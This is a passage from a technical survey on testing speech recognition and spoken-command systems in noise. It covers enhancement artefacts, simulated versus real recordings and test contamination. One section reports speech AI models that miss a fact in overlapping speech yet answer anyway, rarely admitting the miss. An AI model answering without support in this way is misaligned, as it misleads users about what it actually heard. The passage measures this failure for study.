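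How noise is added during training matters as much as whether it is added. If the teacher and student models receive the same distorted recording, the student can copy the teacher's signals, including their traces of the noise. If they receive differently distorted versions of the recording, the student does best by keeping what the versions share, which is the speech. This change alone raised accuracy on the DNS test by 16 points.

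The two papers also report different results for plain HuBERT, which lost 2.0 points with FSD50K noise in the first and 6.4 in the second. In the first, Huang and colleagues adjusted the whole encoder during intent training. The follow-up left the encoder unchanged, as is standard in SUPERB, a collection of speech tasks. Degradation can therefore differ threefold even with the same named model, test commands and noise collection.

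Guimarães and colleagues trained their distilled models in a similar way, but gave the teacher clean speech. The student received the same speech unchanged, with noise at 0 to 20 dB, with reverberation, or with both. The training noise came from MUSAN and UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds, and the room responses were recorded in real rooms. The test used different noise and simulated rooms. The table shows how many points each model's intent accuracy fell from its score on clean speech, before and after the change in training.

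| Distilled model | Noise | Reverberation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilwav2vec2 | 46.2 → 19.5 | 56.8 → 16.4 | 68.7 → 32.9 |
| DistilHuBERT | 45.4 → 11.6 | 46.4 → 10.7 | 69.8 → 28.8 |
| DistilWavLM | 31.6 → 13.2 | 46.5 → 7.6 | 63.2 → 22.2 |

The noise-trained DistilHuBERT got 82.5% right in noise, while its much larger teacher, without noise training, got 78.7%. The 2022 adversarially trained HuBERT, which Guimarães and colleagues also tested, got 91.4%, so the larger model does better when both are trained on noise. Comparing DistilHuBERT with its teacher without accounting for training could therefore make small models look more robust than large ones.

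They then also trained the students to reconstruct the clean waveform. This improved intent accuracy in noise by 5.1 points for Distilwav2vec2 and 1.4 for DistilHuBERT, but lowered it by 1.3 for DistilWavLM. Most of the benefit came from the noisy training data.

### Is familiar noise easier because it is familiar?

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* varies the kind of noise in the training data. Its 40 models have between 20,000 and 37 million parameters and recognise 35 single-word commands. They were trained on clean speech or on speech with vehicle and motor sounds, with explosions and gunshots, or with both kinds of noise. The noisy tests used the training noises, new recordings of the same kinds, or noise from MUSAN.

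The study measures the benefit of training with noise by adding a model's gain on clean speech to its gain on noisy speech and averaging the sum over the 40 models. Training with vehicle noise, which is steady, gave a combined gain of 18 points when the test used the training noises, 18 when it used new recordings of the same kinds of noise, and 5 when it used MUSAN. Training with explosions and gunshots gave 12, 11 and −1. Vehicle noise prepared the models better for other noise, but neither kind prepared them well for MUSAN.

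According to the study, models should not be tested on the noises they were trained with, because they score best on those. Judging by the study's error rates, familiarity with the noises is probably only part of the reason. The next table gives the rates for the best models that use spectrograms as input.

| Test noise at 5 dB | Clean training | Noisy training | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
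| Training noises | 13.2% | 4.8% | 64% |
| New recordings of the same kinds | 15.0% | 5.5% | 63% |
| MUSAN | 12.5% | 6.1% | 51% |

None of these noises were in the clean-trained model's training data, yet it also did better on the "training noises" than on the new recordings, so the training-noise files are easier. Noisy training removed nearly the same share of errors in both cases, so the models had learned about vehicle and explosion noise in general rather than about particular files. Changing the kind of noise did reduce the benefit, as the smaller gain on MUSAN shows. These effects can't be separated without the clean-trained model as a baseline.

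In their tokenizer tests, Song and colleagues trained with 40 of the 50 kinds of sound in a collection called ESC-50 and used the other ten only for testing.

Training on noisy data could make a model less accurate on speakers from other datasets. The best spectrogram model's error rate rose from 2.8% to 5.4% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The noise-trained model that used HuBERT features instead of spectrograms had an error rate of 2.0%.

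The study's separate robustness score does not reflect this drop in accuracy. It divides the gap between a model's two accuracies before noisy training by the gap afterwards, averages this ratio over the models, and subtracts one. Vehicle noise scored 30.4 on Common Voice, by far the highest value in the table, although accuracy fell. A gap can shrink because the higher accuracy drops, and one model with a gap close to zero can dominate the average.

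### When noise removal makes things worse

Enhancement raised intent accuracy in Ali and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it in most other recent tests. Guimarães and colleagues tried two ready-made enhancers, MetricGAN+ and SepFormer, on a keyword task with noise from the DNS Challenge. MetricGAN+ was trained to maximise a score that predicts how good speech sounds to people, and SepFormer was trained to separate speech from noise and reverberation.

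| Encoder | Accuracy on noisy speech | Points lost with MetricGAN+ | Points lost with SepFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 83.8% | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| HuBERT | 84.1% | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| DistilHuBERT | 83.5% | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| LightHuBERT | 82.8% | 9.7 | 2.5 |

Accuracy fell in all eight cases. It fell most for wav2vec 2.0 with MetricGAN+, from 83.84% to 71.31%. Guimarães and colleagues also argue that their noise-trained models beat enhancement, but they tested those models with a different noise collection, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

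For RSA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested three speech LLMs on noisy recordings, with and without first running them through one of four noise-removal programs. They used the Pasture and Classroom scenes with one to four background sounds, which gave 96 comparisons per task. Noise removal raised the word error rate in 95 comparisons and lowered it by 0.01 points in the other. Accuracy on spoken arithmetic fell in all 96. With one classroom sound, Qwen2-Audio solved 62% of the problems from the noisy recordings and 29% to 55% after noise removal, depending on the program.

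Scores for following spoken instructions, the task closest to a voice command, improved in 13 of the 96 cases. Seven of those involved Step-Audio 2 in the Classroom. The program DeepFilterNet raised that model's score at every noise level, and the largest gain was with one sound, from 53.4 to 62.6. The word error rate also rose, from 5.7% to 7.0%. The score of 62.6 is higher than the model's 58.2 on clean speech, which suggests that chance or the grading played a part. The task has only 100 instructions, and a language model graded the answers.

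Zhang and colleagues conclude that traditional noise removal does more damage than noise removal with neural networks. Their evidence is unclear, because the paper describes the program Audio-Denoising as a traditional wavelet method in one place and as a neural network in another. That program added the fewest word errors of the four programs with Qwen2-Audio in the Classroom.

### Artefacts, matched enhancers and the task

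The usual explanation is that enhancement creates artefacts, which are distortions that occur in neither the speech nor the noise. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, divided an enhanced recording into three parts:

enhanced recording = speech + leftover noise + artefacts

The leftover noise is the part of the error left after noise removal that can be rebuilt by scaling and slightly delaying the original speech and noise. The rest counts as artefacts. When each part was turned up or down separately, reducing the artefacts greatly lowered the word error rate of a recogniser trained on noisy speech, while changing the leftover noise made much less difference. The recogniser's training data contained plenty of noise but no artefacts of this kind.

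Adding some of the original noisy recording back to the enhanced one brings back noise but creates no new artefacts, and it therefore helped on both real and simulated recordings. In *Rethinking Processing Distortions*, Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to recordings with competing speakers and reached the same conclusion.

The method also works for speech LLMs. In *Focus Then Listen*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) separated speech from other sounds at −10 dB and measured word error rates.

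| Speech LLM | Noisy recording | Separated speech | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27.45% | 37.50% | 25.39% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 31.67% | 44.41% | 28.41% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 20.42% | 29.12% | 18.61% |

If the separation were perfect, the equal mix would contain the full speech and half the noise amplitude, improving the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB. The models did better with this mix, despite the remaining noise, than with the separated speech. In one example Yin and colleagues examined, the separator had removed a band of low frequencies from the voice.

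Enhancement can increase recognition errors even when a recording has little noise. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, ran MetricGAN+ on 500 recordings of staged medical consultations. Error rates rose for all four recognisers in all ten conditions, including the original recordings without added noise, where they rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points. With hospital noise at 10 dB, enhancement raised Whisper's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%.

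Artefacts explain these losses well, but not why enhancement helped Ali and colleagues' noise-trained model. Their enhancer was trained on the same commands and kinds of noise as the test used, whereas MetricGAN+ and the RSA-Bench programs were ready-made. An enhancer matched to the test should make fewer mistakes and leave fewer artefacts, which is probably the main reason for the difference, though nobody seems to have run both kinds of enhancer on the same intent test.

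Another reason, according to Ali and colleagues, is that a system can identify an intent without recognising every word. Step-Audio 2's results fit this explanation, since its instruction score rose along with its word errors. The keyword task fits less well, because accuracy fell even though that task also has a small set of possible answers. A keyword stands alone, though, so if an artefact damages it, no other words can help. Slots should suffer more than intents for the same reason, but none of these experiments scored the two separately.

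The amount of noise could also matter, since a clean-trained model that gets only 54% right has a lot of room to improve. But heavy noise alone doesn't make enhancement worthwhile. The separated speech did the most harm in Yin and colleagues' loudest condition.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

To compare two designs, a researcher should train both on the same labelled commands, with the same noise recordings at the same levels, and test both on identical noisy files. The first two models in the 2022 HuBERT experiment don't meet this standard because they were trained on different numbers of labelled commands. An enhancer's training data counts as part of the system's training data, so a system whose enhancer learned from kitchen noise has been trained on that noise, even if its intent model was trained only on clean speech.

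To test noisy training, the researcher should keep the design and the commands the same and change only the noise. Each version needs a score on clean recordings and, at every noise level, separate scores for familiar and new noise. A version trained on clean recordings shows whether one set of noises is harder than another. To test enhancement, the researcher should run each version with and without the enhancer, including on clean recordings, because a product that always enhances its input will also do so in a quiet room.

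Researchers rarely have this much control with large pretrained models, because the developers chose the training audio and outsiders can't remove the noise from it. Comparing two such models can still show which one works better in a given noise, but not that its design is the reason.

The noise must also be unrelated to the correct answer. In *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this rule by giving each of four emotions its own background, such as a kitchen or a park, at 10 dB. The emotion recognition model trained on these recordings scored 94.4% on noisy speech but 28.2% on clean speech, barely better than guessing, because it had learned to recognise the backgrounds. A model trained and tested on clean speech scored 59.3%. Enhancement didn't solve the problem. A model trained and tested on enhanced recordings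 still scored 85.4%, far more than the speech alone seems to allow. The same could happen with voice commands if all the requests about ovens came from kitchens and all those about music came from living rooms.

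## What the tables can and cannot say about real use

Most scores for noisy speech come from recordings with noise added by computer. Someone who puts a voice assistant in a kitchen wants to know how often it will do what people ask while the dishwasher runs and the children talk. A simulated test covers only part of that question, but it gives better evidence on that part than recordings from real kitchens could.

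### The case for adding noise by computer

The tables' biggest advantage is that each utterance stays the same at every noise level, so only the noise can lower the score. Field recordings never allow such a clean comparison because nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. The speakers in *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* read the same sentences close to a microphone and in an apartment, but they spoke differently in the two sessions despite careful matching.

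Simulating noise also takes less work than recording it. Testing on SLURP's 13,078 test recordings at five noise levels requires about 53 hours of noisy audio, which a program can mix in an afternoon. People would have to say every request five more times to record the same material in real noise. CHiME-3, a 2015 speech recognition competition, had people read sentences to a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy roads, but its real test set contains 1,320 utterances from only four speakers.

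A laboratory can also test later models on the same simulated files, whereas the noise in a real café changes from one test to the next. The SNR is easy to calculate for simulated files because the experimenter has the speech and the noise separately, but harder for a field recording, which contains only their sum.

### People speak differently in noise

People who talk in a noisy place raise their voices, and usually also speak more slowly and at a higher pitch. This is the Lombard effect, which the French doctor Étienne Lombard described in 1911. A test that adds noise to speech recorded in a quiet room does not capture this effect.

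People tend to speak louder in noise, so the SNR falls by less than the noise rises. If the noise in a kitchen rises by 10 dB and the speaker's voice rises by 4 dB, the SNR falls by only 6 dB. Very low SNRs may therefore be rarer in real use than expected from the noise levels alone. A raised voice also sounds different, and a system trained mostly on calm speech may handle that badly.

CHiME-3 gives an idea of how much this matters. For each real test recording, the same speaker also read the sentence in a soundproof booth. A program then added the noise estimated from the real recording to the booth version, at the same SNR. Only the real recording contains speech produced in that noise. The table shows the word error rates that *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) gives for the competition's baseline recogniser.

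| Speakers | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Four development speakers | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Four test speakers | 33.4% | 21.5% |

For the test speakers, simulated recordings produced about a third fewer errors than real ones. Vincent and colleagues attribute this mostly to the speakers, who were less intelligible in the noisy places than in the booth. The development speakers were about equally intelligible in both. Raising one's voice evidently doesn't always make up for the noise, and some people may have lowered theirs on the buses, where they sat close to other passengers. Each group had four speakers, too few to tell which group is more typical.

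### Whether rankings hold on real recordings

A simulated test can give the wrong error rates and still be useful if it ranks systems correctly, as it often did in CHiME-3. Vincent and colleagues list five neural networks of increasing complexity, all tested without noise removal. From the simplest to the most complex, the word error rate fell from 23.1% to 18.5% on real recordings and from 16.7% to 12.8% on simulated ones, which are similar relative improvements of 20% and 23%. The networks ranked in the same order on both sets of recordings.

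The order broke down for methods that combine the tablet's microphones. These word error rates are for the development speakers.

| Method | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| One microphone | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| MVDR | 18.2% | 10.8% |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.7% | 12.5% |

MVDR (minimum variance distortionless response) looked like the best choice on the simulated recordings but hardly helped on real ones. It keeps sound from the speaker's direction and suppresses as much of the rest as it can. The simulation delayed the speech correctly for each microphone but added no reflections, so all the speech came from exactly one direction. In a real café, reflections from the table and walls shift the apparent direction, and MVDR cancels part of the speech along with the noise. A later version, which estimates from the recording how speech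 reaches each microphone, worked about equally well on both kinds of data and contributed to the winning entry.

Smaller reversals occur too. *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) compares two ways of converting CHiME-3 audio into features for a recogniser. The standard features gave slightly fewer word errors on simulated test recordings (9.7% against 10.0%) but clearly more on real ones (14.0% against 12.0%). A researcher with only the simulated results would have called it a tie or chosen the worse features.

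The REVERB challenge of 2014 did the same kind of comparison for reverberation, with 49 recognition systems. Its hardest simulated room had about the same reverberation time as the real room, 0.7 seconds. Systems that did well in one generally did well in the other, but the best systems still had very different error rates on the two. Part of the difference came from the speech itself, which was harder to recognise in the real set. On clean or headset recordings, a strong recogniser got 3.5% of the words wrong for the simulated set and 6.9% for the real set. Vincent and colleagues point out that the distances between speakers and microphones also differed, which makes the comparison unfair.

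*Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) reports a much closer match between simulated and real speech. Four people read 272 sentences in an apartment and again in a studio. The researchers measured an RIR for every position in the apartment and applied it to the studio speech. They then tested two recognisers, each with three ways of using the microphones. Word error rates were 1.0 to 2.5 points higher on the simulated speech than on the real speech, and the six combinations ranked in the same order on both. The simulation may have worked so much better here than for the CHiME-3 test speakers partly because the main disturbance was reverberation rather than noise, which gave the speakers little reason to raise their voices.

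Systems that learned from simulated data can lose more performance on real recordings. In a competition to improve speech for hearing aids, five teams beat the baseline on simulated data, but only four beat it on data measured in a real room, and by much less. *Overview Of The 2023 Icassp Sp Clarity Challenge* (2023) attributes the loss to a mismatch that harmed the machine-learning methods, and lists differences in the room responses and in how people talk to a distant microphone as possible causes. Even the measured data weren't fully realistic, because the organisers recorded speech and noise separately.

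These comparisons suggest that a ranking from simulated noise is most reliable when the gaps are large and the systems all work on a single channel of audio, as most SLU systems in noise tests do. The speech LLM's lead of 5 to 10 points over the cascade on whole commands in loud babble could well hold in real noise. The differences of a few tenths of a point between the smaller models' slot scores mean very little. But the comparisons measured only word errors or sound quality, and nobody seems to have checked intents and slots in the same way.

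### Close and distant recordings of commands

Two sets of spoken commands could help fill that gap. One is Snips, a set of smart-home commands, which has 2,943 recordings from a close microphone and 2,943 from a distant one, according to Bastianelli and colleagues. It contains 2,912 sentences, each with about one close and one distant recording on average, so a researcher can compare scores at the two distances on nearly the same text.

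SLURP's headset and distant recordings are harder to compare. Only some participants wore a headset, so a difference in scores could partly reflect differences between speakers. A fair comparison would use only the utterances that exist in both versions. Even that couldn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of walking about or facing away, because Bastianelli and colleagues did not log where people stood. Neither Choi and colleagues' pooled scores nor the headset-only scores discussed earlier show how much distance lowers performance.

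Real recordings are also filtered. Bastianelli and colleagues discarded SLURP recordings that a recogniser could not align with the expected text, to remove misread and badly cut requests. Some of the discarded recordings may have been correct requests that were very hard to hear. If so, the remaining distant recordings would be easier to hear than the full set the microphones picked up.

Many recent tests use synthetic speech. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used it for one set of open questions and used recordings from volunteers' own devices for another. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. When the questions were spoken instead of written, the speech LLM VITA lost 0.6 points on the synthetic set and 1.7 on the real one, while Qwen2-Audio lost between 0.3 and 0.4 points on both. The two sets contain different questions, so the voices may not be the only cause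 of VITA's larger loss on real speech. Still, testing on the synthetic set alone would have shown a much smaller gap between the two models' losses.

Chen and colleagues also found that models ranked similarly across speech synthesisers. The choice of synthesiser therefore seems to matter little to the ranking, but the ranking could still be different with human speakers.

### Microphones, movement and the wake word

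In most noise tests, the system receives a finished single-channel recording. A smart speaker first captures sound with several microphones, combines their signals, adjusts the volume and removes the music it is playing. A test that skips these steps can make a product look worse than it is. In the CHiME-3 table above, aligning and adding the microphone signals removed a third of the errors on real recordings.

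The position of a microphone can greatly affect the error rate. One of the six microphones on the CHiME-3 tablet faced backwards. When Vincent and colleagues gave the same recogniser the same real utterances from each microphone, it got 17% of the words wrong with the best one and 65% with the backward-facing one. The choice of microphone for the training data made little difference. Holding a phone the wrong way round or covering a microphone with a finger may cause more errors than being on a noisy street.

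When someone says "set a timer" while walking from the sink to the fridge, the RIR changes with every word, but simulations usually apply one RIR to the whole recording. In CHiME-3, speaker movement was at most weakly related to word errors, but those speakers sat or stood within about half a metre of the tablet. Turning away from a smart speaker across the room probably increases errors more.

Noise tests also leave out the steps a voice assistant needs to capture a request. It normally has to detect a wake word, then find where the request begins and ends. If it detects the wake word in 90% of attempts in a noisy room and gets the intent right in 75% of the requests it receives, only 67.5% of attempts succeed, though the table would show 75%. If noise makes the device stop listening too early, it may miss the last word of "set an alarm for seven thirty" and fill the time slot with only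 "seven".

The opposite error is to respond when nobody has asked for anything. A test made up only of commands can't reveal this error, because every recording has a correct intent. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with staged conversations between two or three people and an assistant. The recording stops while the people are talking only to each other, so the assistant should stay silent. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway in 21.5% of the English cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%, Qwen3-Omni in 92.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni in all of them.

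Qwen2.5-Omni has the best intent scores of the speech LLMs in Choi and colleagues' babble test. That result measures how well it interprets a command, so it doesn't conflict with the other result, which measures whether it detects that there is no command. A product can put a wake-word detector in front of the model, but that won't help if people start talking to each other after the wake word.

Xiong and colleagues also had a bystander say something irrelevant while the assistant was answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave a fully correct answer in 86.5% of these cases and Qwen3-Omni in 43.6%. Babble with three to seven voices doesn't test whether a model can ignore a bystander's remark, because it rarely contains a sentence that a model could mistake for a new request.

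### Sorting natural recordings by noise level

Researchers can sort natural recordings by how noisy they already are and score each group separately, instead of adding noise. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) does this to check the robustness of a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. Natural recordings capture the effects of raised voices, movement and real microphones, which simulations leave out.

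The first difficulty is estimating the noise level, because the speech and the noise are already mixed. A program can compare the loudness of the pauses with that of the speech, but this misses a door slam in the middle of a word. The CHiME-3 organisers used a second microphone close to the speaker's mouth. They filtered its signal to match the speech that reached the tablet, subtracted the result from the tablet's recording, and treated the remainder as noise. But the close microphone also picked up background noise, breathing and pops. Noise that leaks into the speech estimate makes the SNR look higher than it was.

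A more serious weakness is that other things change along with the noise. The buses were the quietest of the four CHiME-3 settings and the roadsides were among the loudest. Yet one of Vincent and colleagues' recognisers got 32.8% of the words wrong on the buses and only 12.4% beside the roads. A reader of a table sorted by loudness could wrongly conclude that traffic noise makes speech easier to recognise. Reflections from the hard surfaces of the bus may have caused some of the errors, and people may have spoken more quietly there.

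The problem gets worse with many languages. Keren and colleagues commissioned recordings in languages with little other data, from native speakers who often live in remote regions. If those recordings are noisier than average, the errors in the noisy group could come from the language as much as from the noise. Comparing quiet and noisy recordings within each language would help, though the speakers and sentences would still differ.

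Sorted recordings are better for comparing two systems than for measuring how much noise harms one of them. Both systems receive the same recordings, so differences in language or speaking style affect both. A study that also adds noise to clean speech can check whether the system that performs better in simulated noise also performs better on the naturally noisy group.

### Weighting the scores for a particular place

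Readers can use a table with one column per noise level to estimate a system's score in a particular place if they know how often each level occurs there. The estimate is the average of the scores, weighted by each level's share of the requests. The example below uses the larger speech LLM's SLURP intent scores in babble, from Choi and colleagues, with two invented mixes of noise levels.

| Condition | Intent accuracy | Share in a quiet home | Share in a busy kitchen |
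|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.0% | 70% | 10% |
| 15 dB | 81.3% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 dB | 74.9% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 dB | 59.5% | – | 30% |
| 0 dB | 33.3% | – | 10% |
| Weighted accuracy | | about 84% | about 69% |

For the quiet home, the sum is 0.7 × 86.0 + 0.2 × 81.3 + 0.1 × 74.9, or about 84%. The same model would fail on 16 requests in a hundred in the quiet home and 31 in the kitchen. A plain average of the five scores is 67%, which is close to the kitchen figure by coincidence and 17 points too low for the quiet home.

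The cascade from the same experiment would score about 79% and 62%, so the speech LLM's lead grows from 5 points to 7. In other cases the weights decide which system is better. The invented systems A and B from the first section are an example. If 70% of requests are clean, 20% are at 20 dB and 10% are at 10 dB, A has an average intent accuracy of 88.0% and B has 85.1%. If 10% are clean, 30% are at 20 dB, 40% are at 10 dB and 20% are at 0 dB, B is ahead with 77.3% to A's 75.1%.

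The result depends heavily on the loudest conditions. Moving a tenth of the kitchen's requests from 10 dB to 0 dB lowers the speech LLM's accuracy by 4.2 points, several times the sampling error of a test with 13,078 recordings. A better estimate of the mix of noise levels would therefore often improve the forecast more than a larger test set.

The shares should be based on requests, not hours. A kitchen may be noisy for only two hours a day, but people may make most of their requests then, because their hands are busy. People also repeat failed requests, which raises the share of requests made in noise. Those who know that the assistant fails beside the extractor fan may move away from the fan or stop asking, so the mix of noisy and quiet requests depends partly on the system.

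Averaging is exact for accuracy and exact match but only approximate for slot F1, because the number of slots a system outputs can change with the noise. The correct method for F1 is to weight the counts of correct, spurious and missed slots before calculating the score. A weighted score also leaves out whatever the simulation left out. Here, using it means assuming that a busy kitchen sounds like babble and that people talk there as calmly as SLURP's participants did.

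### Wrong actions and missed words

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Playing the wrong song wastes a few seconds, while unlocking the front door because of a misheard request could be dangerous. Accuracy also counts asking the speaker to repeat a request as an error, the same as doing the wrong thing.

Suppose one system acts on all 100 requests and gets 90 right. A second gets 85 right, asks for a repeat 12 times and does the wrong thing 3 times. The first is more accurate, but if a wrong action is as annoying as five repeats, its errors are as annoying as 50 repeats, compared with 27 for the second system's errors and repeats combined. The second is better whenever a wrong action is more than about 1.7 times as annoying as a repeat. A noise test that reports correct actions, requests to repeat and wrong actions separately lets readers apply their own weights.

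Xiong and colleagues measured whether models report that they missed something. In 96 English conversations, the fact needed for the answer occurs only in background speech that overlaps with foreground speech. They mixed the two at seven levels, with the background ranging from 8 dB louder than the foreground to 8 dB quieter. Three paid workers did the same task.

| | Background 8 dB stronger | Background 8 dB weaker |
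|---|---|---|
| People who recovered the fact, average | 98.5% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the fact | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted a miss | 44.4% of misses | 6.2% of misses |
| GPT Audio 1.5 admitted a miss | 23.3% of misses | 10.5% of misses |

People were 36 points better than the best model in the easiest condition but no better in the hardest. Testing only the hardest condition would have suggested that Gemini hears as well as people do.

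The drop in Gemini's admissions is more worrying. Calculated from the published percentages, Gemini missed the fact in 36 of the 96 conversations at the easiest level and admitted it in 16, leaving 20 unsupported answers. At the hardest level it missed the fact in 81 and admitted it in 5, leaving 76. An accuracy table would show only that correct answers fell from 60 to 15. GPT Realtime 2.1 admitted between 42% and 56% of its misses at every level, so a model doesn't necessarily admit a smaller share of its misses as the speech gets harder to hear.

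Some of the wrong answers followed a pattern. Across three models, the share of answers that gave the prominent foreground fact instead of the background one rose from 6.9% to 18.4%. In a home, the equivalent would be an assistant that acts on speech from the television instead of the user's. The test uses synthetic voices and scripted conversations, and its comparison group is only three people, but the 36-point gap is much too large to depend on a few conversations.

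### When a model has adapted to the test recordings

Most noise tests start from public recordings, which developers may have used to train or select their models. Adding noise doesn't necessarily remove the advantage this gives. Reverberation didn't remove it for Cohere-Transcribe in the test by Lebryk and colleagues described earlier, which used VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. The table shows how often four recognisers repeated mistakes from VoxPopuli's official transcripts, and so were marked correct for something the speaker did not say. It covers the original recordings and the same recordings with Gaussian noise added at 10 dB.

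| Recogniser | Original recordings | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 29% | 29% |
| Canary-Qwen | 22% | 3% |
| Higgs-Audio | 20% | 7% |
| Parakeet | 17% | 4% |

This can distort a noise test. Cohere-Transcribe keeps its undeserved credit in noise, so its noisy score is too good. Canary-Qwen loses most of its credit, so its measured degradation is too large. The mistakes affect roughly 3% of the words in the official transcripts. By that estimate, Canary-Qwen's word error rate would rise by about 0.6 points in noise even if it recognised every word as well as before. At 10 dB, where a good recogniser may lose only a point or two, a rise of 0.6 points could change the ranking.

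Lebryk and colleagues also silenced numbers in the recordings. Cohere-Transcribe still wrote the correct number in 18.5% of the VoxPopuli cases they compared, but in only 7.4% of cases from June 2026 parliamentary recordings, which are newer than its training data. Context explains some of the correct guesses, and the sentences in the two sets differ. But in a separate comparison with identical sentences, the original recordings also helped this model more than synthetic versions in unfamiliar voices did.

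The cause is uncertain, because repeatedly choosing whichever model scores best on a benchmark could produce the same pattern as training on the test recordings. In the public copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, yet the models did no better on those speakers. Whisper, one of the most common recognisers in SLU cascades, repeated only about 2% of the mistakes.

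The study covers transcription, so it is an open question whether SLU systems do the same with SLURP or Fluent Speech Commands. The silencing test would be easy to adapt. A researcher could silence the word "kitchen" in "turn up the heat in the kitchen" and count how often the system still identifies the right room. If the system succeeds far more often on the public recordings than on new recordings of the same sentences, it is using something other than the speech, and its scores in noise would be as suspect as its scores on clean audio.
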